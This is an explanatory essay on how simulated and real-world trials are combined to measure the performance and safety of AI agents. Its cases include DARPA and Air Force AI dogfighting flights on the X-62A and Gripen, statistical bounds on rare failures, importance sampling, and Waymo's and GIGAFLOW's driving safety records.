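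The simulators only help choose the stakes. When the gambler bets against a success rate of m = 0.5, a stake of 1 multiplies the money by 1.5 at each success, so ruling out that rate takes eight successes in a row. If the simulators predict a high success rate, the gambler might stake 1.9 and need only five, although a single failure would then wipe out 95 percent of the money. Bad simulators lead to bad bets and wide intervals, but the intervals stay valid. With up to 30 real trials, the intervals were about 32 percent narrower than those of the other methods that Chen and Weng tested. But because only real outcomes count as evidence, this approach can't make 100 real trials as informative as 500, which pairs with a very high ρ can do.

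### When the conditions of use change

All the paired methods assume that the policy stays the same throughout, so a software update requires new real trials. They also assume that the paired and extra simulated trials come from the same mix of conditions. SureSim's second test may have violated this assumption, since the extra simulated objects came from a different collection. The simulated robot averaged 0.820 on the objects used in the real trials and 0.772 on the extra objects, which lowers the estimate of real performance from 0.825 to 0.777. If the second collection was simply harder, the estimate should not have been lowered.

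Randomly misplacing an object when setting up a real trial to match its simulated pair lowers the correlation ρ but doesn't bias the estimate. Adjusting the simulator until it matches the paired trials is worse, because the remaining differences between simulation and reality then look smaller than they would in new trials.

Above all, the real trials must represent the conditions in which the agent will be used. Luo and colleagues warn that testers often collect data mainly from interesting or safety-critical situations. A drone's real trials would be unrepresentative, for example, if its test flights took place in calm air 80 percent of the time but customers flew it in wind half the time.

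| | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 95% | 80% |
| Windy | 55% | 50% |
| Average in the tests | 87% | 74% |
| Average in use | 75% | 65% |

If the testers ignore the change, they will report 87 percent, which is 12 points too high, and the narrower interval from the simulated flights will make them more confident in that figure. They could instead run the large simulated set with the new mix of weather, which would lower the estimate to 87 − (74 − 65) = 78 percent. That is still 3 points too high, and more simulated flights won't remove the bias, because the simulator's error is 15 points in calm air and only 5 in wind.

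It is sounder to estimate the success rate in each kind of weather separately and then average the rates in the new proportions. This gives the correct 75 percent on average. But if only 20 of 100 real flights were windy, the uncertainty from real trials alone grows from about ±7 to ±11 points. If none were windy, the testers have no evidence from real trials about half of the drone's future flights.

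Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, evaluated a driving policy trained in the United States and intended for Germany. They used the American results only to train a model that predicts the policy's error from a scene. They then estimated the policy's error in Germany from German tests and the model's predictions for nearly 87,000 German scenes where the policy had not been tested. The estimate's variance was 15 to 20 percent lower than with the German tests alone, so the American data replaced only a small part of the testing in Germany.

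## Moving from simulated dogfights to real jets in stages

The US Air Force and DARPA moved AI agents from simulated dogfights to real jets in stages, replacing something simulated with the real thing each time. Real trials are most useful when they match the conditions in which people will use the agent, but an untested agent in a real dogfight could kill the crews of both aircraft.

| Stage | What becomes real | What stays simulated | Example |
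|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | Everything | Billions of practice dogfights |
| High-fidelity simulator | A pilot watching from the cockpit | Aircraft, opponent, weapons | Missile-evasion agents, 2025 |
| Ground tests | The aircraft's computers, engine and controls | Flight | Converted F-16s, before June 2026 |
| Flight against a simulated opponent | Aircraft, air, G-forces | Opponent, weapons | December 2022 |
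| Flight against a crewed jet | Opponent | Weapons, most of the sensing | September 2023 |
| Flight with live sensors | Information about the target | Weapons | April 2026 |

The examples come from several programmes, and no single agent went through every stage. The order of the stages still helps developers find the cause of a problem. If an agent beats a simulated opponent on the ground but loses to the same opponent while flying a real jet, the cause must be the aircraft, the air or the connection between agent and aircraft.

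DARPA had planned a further stage with smaller aircraft, but its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme could go straight to a full-size jet because the Air Force already had one designed for risky experiments. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron said that skipping the stage saved a year or more.

### The X-62A and its safety limits

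The jet is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used for more than two decades. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Lockheed Martin flight controls engineer Que Harris explains that agents send the jet commands as if they were controlling a simulated model of it. Because the commands are the same kind in both places, developers should have less to rewrite when they move an agent from the simulator to the jet, and fewer chances to introduce errors.

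Two pilots sit in the X-62A during AI flights and can switch the agent off. The jet also has automatic "safety trips", which The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes:

1. The system monitors more than 200 limits.
2. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the agent.
3. It stabilises the aircraft.
4. It hands control to a safety pilot.

The limits cover the permitted range of flight, collisions with the ground or other aircraft, and unauthorised use of weapons. The basic system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers did not change it when they upgraded the jet for machine learning, so it doesn't depend on the agent having learned anything correctly. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but told The Air Current that every test had been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

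The accident record reflects the agent, the trips and the pilots together. An agent that would have crashed once in 50 flights on its own could have the same record, because the trips and the pilots might have prevented every crash.

A trip also ends the test, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to fly close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system that they tested on the X-62A. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. In simplified form,

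command = (1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (backup command),

where λ is 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and rises towards 1 as it gets close to breaking one. To set λ, the system keeps predicting what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. Suppose the altitude floor is 5,000 feet and the jet is diving through 8,000. If the recovery would bottom out at 5,600 feet, the real margin is 600 feet rather than 3,000, and the system starts to take over.

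Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the safety system kept the jet within limits on G-force, altitude and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was always human, so the flights did not test the system with an AI agent. The system also makes its predictions with a model of the aircraft, so it is itself a small simulator and can have errors. But it only has to predict one manoeuvre, so errors have less time to build up than over a whole dogfight.

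### The first flights, against simulated opponents

AI agents flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The ACE programme tested dogfighting within visual range, while AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) programme tested one-on-one combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at opponents too far away to see. Both programmes used simulated opponents.

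EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the 2020 contest supplied the ACE agents. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of that contest, in 2021. The purchase directly links the simulated 5–0 win to the real jet, although the agents that flew had to obey rules that Heron's 2020 agent did not.

Hefron said the flights had no major problems but that there were "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he didn't specify. In April 2024 he again mentioned gaps between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Outsiders can't use the flights to correct a simulated score without knowing how large these gaps were, or even whether the agents flew better or worse than expected.

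The flights did show that developers could respond quickly to what they learned. Engineers switched between the two programmes' agents in minutes, and an AACO official said that the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Gray told the Associated Press that until you fly, "it's all guesswork" (*An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Simulators predict some things well, so this is an exaggeration, but developers can use flight data to learn which predictions to trust.

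### The rules missing from the early simulations

Hefron also told reporters that the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. Those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the team added such rules before the live flights. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent which won all five simulated matches against a human had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

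A missing structural limit could easily change who wins a dogfight, because the tightest turns put the greatest load on the aircraft. In a level turn, the rate of turn is

ω = g√(n² − 1) / v,

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load on the aircraft in multiples of its weight. At 300 metres per second, a 9 G turn changes the jet's direction by about 17 degrees a second. If a simulated jet could pull 12 G unharmed, it would turn at about 22 degrees a second. After ten seconds it would have turned 56 degrees further than a jet that stayed at 9 G, which could be enough to point its nose at the opponent.

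The 12 G figure is only an illustration. Hefron did not say how often the agents overloaded the simulated aircraft, or how much their win rate fell once they had to stop. The fall may have been small, but the original win rate came from a policy that could do things the real jet must not do, so it isn't evidence about the policy that later flew. Someone would have to measure the new policy's win rate under the new rules, first in the simulator and then in the air.

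An agent trained with the limit can learn tactics that work within it. If developers only add a system that blocks dangerous commands, the aircraft is safe, but the agent may keep planning turns it can't complete. The ACE team used both kinds of protection, adding rules before the flights and keeping the X-62A's safety trips.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human pilot in another F-16. The trials lasted a couple of weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The agents first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose engagements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This is probably their closing speed,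 because the Associated Press gives just over 550 miles per hour for the X-62A in a later dogfight.

According to official accounts, the programme made 21 test flights, but sources differ on whether these include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfighting began, and The War Zone gives the same order of events. Defense One counts 21 flights from December 2022 through September 2023, which seems to include the dogfights. Either way, the number of flights against a crewed jet in that first series is not public. The Associated Press reported about two dozen similar flights between then and May 2024.

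Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and crews sometimes switched between versions in the air. The speed of correction is impressive, but the changes weaken the flights as evidence about reliability. Each version flew only some of the flights, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another, so the 21 accident-free flights can't be counted as successful trials of a single agent.

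The safety pilots never took over from the AI, according to the magazine Aerospace America, and Kohler says they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Neither account gives the number of automatic safety trips, which can disconnect the agent before a pilot decides to act. An assessor would want the number of pilot takeovers, the number of automatic trips, and the reason for each trip.

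According to DARPA's video, the agents also broke no training rules. Following those rules meant giving up the close head-on attacks that had won Heron most of its fights in 2020. This made the agents much safer to fly with, but it made the 2020 score less relevant to how well they would fight.

#### What officials meant by trust

James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said trust in ACE meant compliance with the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn. The question was whether an agent could achieve an engagement's objectives while following those norms. It did not have to fly like a human, and Valpiani said the agents sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

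This definition is useful because outsiders with the flight records could check it. But it covers only the engagements flown. An agent that follows the rules in planned training fights might still break them when its sensors fail or its opponent does something reckless.

ACE also studied whether pilots were willing to let an agent fly while they managed the wider battle. Test pilots flew in L-29 training jets whose cockpit sensors measured their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about how much the pilots trusted the AI. This kind of trust can be misplaced, because a pilot may be relaxed even when the agent is unreliable.

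#### Who won

The win-loss record is classified, so no public evidence shows that the agents' superiority over humans in simulation carried over to real jets. Hefron fairly described the programme's aim as establishing a safe way to test AI agents in combat manoeuvres, and argued that asking who won therefore missed the point.

The few public remarks about results differ. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that some versions were already beating human pilots, but gave no numbers. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent won 99.9 percent of engagements and was "superhuman". This is a manufacturer's claim, and Tseng did not say how many of the engagements were simulated.

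Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a more modest account of a May 2024 flight in the X-62A. The jet flew about 10 or 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience, and he called it "roughly an even fight", according to DefenseScoop. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

Tseng's figure and Kendall's description are very unlikely to refer to the same conditions, because an agent that wins 99.9 percent of its fights has only about a 1 percent chance of losing at least one of 12. Tseng was probably counting simulated fights, in which case the contrast would suggest a large sim-to-real gap. But Kendall gave an impression rather than a score. Even if the agent had won six of 12 fights, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 79 percent.

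In the real flights, the machine also kept one of its main advantages from 2020. Valpiani told Aerospace America in July 2026 that agents on the X-62A had had "perfect" information and had worked with simulations instead of live sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an experimental test pilot, lists real sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the X-62A work did not include. The human pilot now had a real cockpit, view and G-forces, which made the contest fairer in some respects, but not in what each side knew about the other.

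### Missile evasion and the question of transfer

Have Remy, a project in 2025, was more directly about moving from simulation to reality. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division to train agents that could dodge missiles. Aerospace America interviewed two of the participants from the Air Force, James Wang and Young Wu, who described the process:

1. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents.
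2. Engineers trained them in simple simulations with randomized conditions.
3. The best agents moved on to medium- and then high-fidelity simulators.
4. In the last simulator, the students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in flight.
5. At least five agents flew the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights.

On each flight, the crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control. They took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits. Then they could set up another attempt.

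The missile and its warning signal were both simulated. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says that the AI "detected" the missile, but no sensor had to find a real one. The flights therefore tested whether the agents could control a real aircraft as they had controlled a simulated one. They could not have revealed any differences between how the simulated missile behaved and how real missiles behave.

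The agents mostly rolled and turned as the pilots expected. But in one case, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Someone watching from the cockpit can't tell whether such a manoeuvre is a good tactic that the agent learned in simulation or a mistake caused by differences between the simulation and the real aircraft.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes monitoring software the company developed to assess how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its simulated behaviour. The company also says its engineers could recreate the real behaviour in the simulator, then correct and retest an agent within hours.

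According to the company, the project covered more than 100 test points (individual planned trials) and demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". Wang, Wu and a Lockheed Martin manager agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to real flight. They stressed that the aim was not to measure how many missiles the agents dodged, since some were impossible to evade.

That is a sensible reason not to judge the project by its evasion rate alone, but each flight could still be compared with a simulation of the same scenario, including the impossible ones. This would give more than 100 pairs, which is more than many robot-arm studies use. It would also provide a fresh test of agents chosen from dozens, whose simulated scores were probably too high. Lockheed Martin's account gives neither the evasion rates nor the size of the differences between flight and simulation. The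 claim of robust transfer therefore rests on the judgement of people involved in the project, who were well placed to judge but had an interest in its success.

### Flying with live sensors

In April 2026, a project called Have Heat tested an agent with less than perfect information. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracks other aircraft by their heat, and the agent used its data to fly the jet into position against a real T-38 training aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms that the agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target.

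*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) repeats the count of 27, but none of these accounts gives the number of attempts, so the 27 successes could have come from 27 tries or from 40. A Lockheed Martin vice president said that the AI could "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action, but its reliability can't be judged without the number of attempts. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight. It ends when the jet reaches a suitable position, and neither the company nor the Air Force reports that the T-38 tried to escape or confuse the sensor.

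A Swedish programme had already combined live sensors with a crewed opponent. On 28 May 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, took control of a Saab Gripen E fighter. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range and told the Gripen E's pilot when to fire. A safety pilot was ready to take over, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

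Saab (2025) says the tests used sensor data to track the target and varied the starting distances and speeds. The team also switched off data from the command system to see how Centaur performed without it. This begins to test the effect of degraded information, which the earlier American flights left out. But losing one known source of data at a planned moment is easier to handle than having an enemy jam the radar or feed it false targets. Saab does not report how much worse Centaur performed without the data.

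In November 2026, Saab revealed that it had also been flying its own agents on the Gripen E for around two years. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that one agent controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios. Peter Nilsson, who heads advanced programmes at Saab, said that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the remaining delay was on the Swedish customer's side. *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (AIN, 2026) quotes his estimate that the customer would need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them.

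Nilsson may be right, but this is a manufacturer's statement about its own product, without published results. Saab also emphasises that its new computing centre can run a one-hour test flight a billion times in the period that once allowed 1,200, but all of those flights include whatever errors the simulator contains.

The Gripen E also takes a different approach to safety from the X-62A. Its software separates mission functions, such as tactics, from the functions that keep the aircraft flying. Saab says this allows the company to fly an AI agent outside military test ranges without a special experimental aircraft. The separation should stop a fault in the agent from disabling the flight controls, but the agent could still choose a bad tactic or steer a working aircraft to the wrong place.

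### Ordinary F-16s and combat beyond visual range

The Air Force has converted several ordinary F-16s to carry AI agents, under a programme called VENOM. King (2026) describes the order of the tests in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Simulations began in 2024, followed by months of ground tests of the engines, instruments and new equipment. Pilots flew the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they worked safely, and an agent took control in July. Flying the jets without the agent first was useful because a fault in the new equipment could otherwise have looked like a fault in the AI.

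The new equipment connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026). On the first AI flight, the pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took it back to land.

These jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, or AIR, which aims at combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters as routine by September 2026, so longer distances are the next step. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the tests would follow roughly the order in which human pilots train:

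1. Basic dogfighting.
2. One against one, at growing distances.
3. Two against two, which requires an agent to coordinate with a partner and share out targets.
4. Four against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to learn.

The agents will have the same sensors and the same limits on what they know as human pilots in the fleet, and will eventually face electronic warfare. Valpiani said all earlier American work of this kind had used some form of simulation in place of a pilot's real experience. The infrared tests three months before seem to be a partial exception, but they involved one sensor and one target. AIR would be the first of these American programmes to test whether agents can fight when an opponent is trying to mislead them. DARPA acknowledged in its July announcement that many hard questions about performance and trustworthiness remained.

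Even after good results, an agent would still need certification, the process by which authorities approve an aircraft for regular use. In 2024, Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems, partly because people can't fully understand how the agents reach their decisions. The X-62A flights could go ahead without certification because the safety trips and the pilots limited what an agent could do. The flights are evidence that an unproven agent can fly safely under such supervision, but not that the agent itself is safe.

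DARPA's *AIR* describes a plan to move the technology to uncrewed aircraft after the F-16 tests. That will change the safety system as well as the agent's surroundings. When a safety trip disconnects an agent on the X-62A, a person takes over. On an uncrewed jet, another program would have to complete the recovery and decide whether to go home, continue the mission or return control to the agent that caused the problem.

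## Estimating rare failures: automated driving

The X-62A's 21 accident-free flights used several versions of its agents, but even 21 such flights by one finished agent would be weak evidence of safety. Safety is harder to demonstrate than skill because it depends on events that almost never occur in ordinary tests. Automated driving offers unusually good public evidence on this problem because companies simulate billions of miles, drive hundreds of millions without a human at the wheel, and must report their crashes to US regulators.

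### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent.

1. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95 percent upper bound sets this chance to 5 percent, as with Falco's five wins, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

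For 21 flights without an accident, the exact bound on the accident rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13 percent per flight, so these flights can't rule out a rate of one accident in eight flights.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a developer would need

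3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are much easier to study. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula asks for only about 4 million clean miles.

The 275 million miles are enough only if no deaths occur. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that accurate measurement may be impossible until large numbers of these cars are on the road, when the public is already exposed to the risk.

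The formula also assumes independent trials, but cars that run the same software share the same faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes seven Waymo robotaxis entering freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Millions of miles driven without failure on roads without construction would not have made these incidents less likely.

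In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without some prior reason to think it safe, so the useful calculation is how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose a car's death rate is either 0.1 or 5 per 100 million miles, and it then drives 50 million miles without a death. A developer who was 90 percent sure of the lower rate can now be 99 percent sure, and one who was 50 percent sure can now be 92 percent sure. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, because the result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which has to be justified with other evidence.

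### Replays, reconstructions and searches

Much of that other evidence comes from simulation. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic with the new software driving one of the cars. In a pure replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever that car does. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

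Developers can make the other vehicles react by giving them a behaviour model, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, but the choice of model changes the score. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested the same driving policies in two kinds of traffic. One policy had at-fault collisions in 3.2 percent of scenarios with the Intelligent Driver Model and 4.1 percent with the alternative, apparently replayed human driving. That difference could be due to chance, but it was in the same direction for nine differently trained policies. The 0.9-percentage-point difference is far larger than the failure rates that matter for a safety claim.

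Engineers can also reconstruct real crashes in simulation and replace one of the drivers with their software. Waymo did this with fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second figure is more informative, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver will usually prevent the crash that driver started.

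Reconstruction covers only crashes that humans had, so it misses those that only the software would cause. Suppose human drivers would have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and the software would avoid 90 of them but cause 30 that a human would have avoided. The software would have 40 fatal crashes, but reconstructions would show only 10.

A program can find new kinds of crash by varying the speed and timing of other road users until the simulated car hits something. This is a good way to find bugs, but a list of 50 simulated crashes doesn't give a crash rate, because some may need a coincidence that happens once a century and others may happen every week.

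### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns dangerous simulated cases into a rate. Developers run those cases more often than they occur in reality and then count each crash for correspondingly less. If case x makes up a share p(x) of real trips and a share q(x) of simulated ones, each crash in that case gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and

estimated crash rate = (sum of the weights of all crashes) / (number of simulated trips).

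The estimate is right on average as long as every case that can lead to a crash has some chance of appearing in the simulation.

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone steps out like this on one trip in 10,000 and that the car hits them 2 percent of the time. The true rate would then be two such crashes per million trips.

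1. The developers simulate 10,000 trips and have someone step out in half of them.
2. The car crashes in about 2 percent of those 5,000 trips, or 100 times.
3. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
4. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002, or two per million trips.

With 100 crashes, the standard error is about 10 percent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes, so importance sampling cuts the work by a factor of 5,000.

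The method has not reduced the dependence on assumptions. The developers chose the figure of one in 10,000, and the 2 percent depends on how simulated pedestrians behave. If real pedestrians are less likely than simulated ones to stop when they notice the car, the true share might be 6 percent.

| People step out, per 10,000 trips | Car hits them | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 |
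| 3 | 2% | 6 |
| 1 | 6% | 6 |
| 3 | 6% | 18 |

Running more simulated trips would narrow the error bar around 2 but would not show that the correct answer is 18. Unlike control variates, importance sampling alone uses no real-world outcomes that could correct the estimate.

Missing cases are worse. Suppose the car also has a fault that causes a crash on one ordinary trip in a million, which raises the true rate from two to three crashes per million trips. The simulation contains only 5,000 ordinary trips, so there is a 99.5 percent chance that the fault never appears and the estimate stays at two. If the fault does appear, the crash has a weight of about 2 instead of 0.0002, and the estimate jumps to about 200. A developer might well dismiss that result as a glitch.

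Even so, the method is useful because it replaces one quantity that nobody can measure with two that are easier to check. A fleet that makes a million trips would have only about two of these crashes, too few to estimate a rate. It would encounter about 100 people stepping out, enough to measure how often that happens to within about 20 percent. Engineers can then test the car's response on a closed track with a dummy. The argument is fairly strong for rare but familiar hazards, but it fails for hazards that no fleet has recorded, because developers can only guess how often those occur.

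### GIGAFLOW's 17.5 years between incidents

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving policy that averaged over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in simulation. A team at Apple trained the policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without recordings of human drivers. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, and cost less than $5 per million kilometres.

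One neural network controlled every road user, from lorries to pedestrians. The team varied each one's size, destination and reward, so that some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a very few would drive against the traffic. Each agent could see the positions and speeds of others nearby but not their goals or driving style, so it had to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

The 17.5-year figure comes from an easier version of the same simulator. For that test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often, and set every road user to put safety first. They were therefore measuring how rarely careful copies of one policy have incidents with one another. For comparison, they give the human average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres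 for a narrower set of driving in San Francisco. American drivers share the road with drunk, distracted and impatient people, so the comparison does not show that the policy is three or four times as safe as they are. The researchers present the figure as a demonstration of robust traffic simulation.

They also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised system on each. One of these, CARLA, uses rule-based traffic and staged hazards. They attribute a third of all infractions there to gridlock among the simulator's own cars, and a fifth to pedestrians or cyclists who darted out and did not react. The other two use short scenes from real recordings.

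| | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,118 | 44,097 |
| Collisions | 15 | 187 |
| Scene began invalid, or sensor noise | 9 | about 78 |
| Due to other road users | 6 | about 104 |
| Policy at fault | 0 | 5 |

The researchers assigned the blame themselves, but they published videos of every infraction, and many of their explanations are plausible. For example, no driver could avoid a collision when the simulator starts a scene with a pedestrian inside the car.

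Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 add up to less than 4,410 kilometres. The researchers blame the policy for five collisions, which works out to at most about 880 kilometres per collision, compared with over 3 million kilometres in GIGAFLOW. The Waymax figure isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the scenes are brief and may be busier than average. But the interval between incidents fell by a factor of more than 3,000 when the scenes and the other road users changed, so the 17.5 years isn't a property of the policy alone.

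The study was "conducted entirely in simulation", and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the policy. They also largely left out perception, so the policy did not have to detect objects such as cyclists in camera images.

*TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps, with agents that all had the same kind of dynamics. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can drift away from human habits and fail to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach with other software, but their models did not match GIGAFLOW's performance. This may be due more to their software or training than to a flaw in the original, but the result is not yet easy to repeat.

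### Waymo's record on real streets

These figures can be compared with the long real-world record of Waymo's robotaxis. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The rates below are per million miles.

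| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 percent, but even the low end is a very large reduction.

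The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. But it covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow, and cannot adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison measures Waymo's safety against current traffic rather than against an alert driver. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raised the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent that are not reported to the police, and that estimate may be wrong for a particular city.

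An independent study by IIHS, a US road-safety institute, supports the main conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. *Autonomous Advancement* (Collision Repair Mag) gives the rates, over nearly 50 million miles, as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. It also reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. According to the abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, the results apply only to the driverless vehicles it examined.

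Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the company says this is still too few to compare deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure was the minimum for a single unchanging system with no deaths in crashes of any cause, whereas Waymo's total combines many software releases. Waymo argues that grouping releases is normal in vehicle safety research. Grouping them is reasonable for judging the service so far, but less so for judging the next release.

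This record is strong evidence about Waymo's cars but only indirect evidence about its simulator, because it compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers rather than with crashes forecast in simulation. Waymo relies heavily on simulation, with billions of virtual miles, but it also uses road testing, remote staff who can advise a car when it needs help, and limits on where and when the cars drive. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes to the record.

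Waymo (2026) describes a learned world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D scenes. The model produces camera images and lidar data, which measure distance with laser pulses. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car along a different path from the one it took, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Because Genie 3 was trained on a wide range of videos, the model can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

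Waymo's simulated scenes make it possible to test a car's response to events that no company could stage, but they don't show how often those events happen, which must be known for importance sampling. Waymo's description also includes no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on roads. Simulated flood water, for example, may look realistic but have the wrong depth.

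### Faults that reached the road

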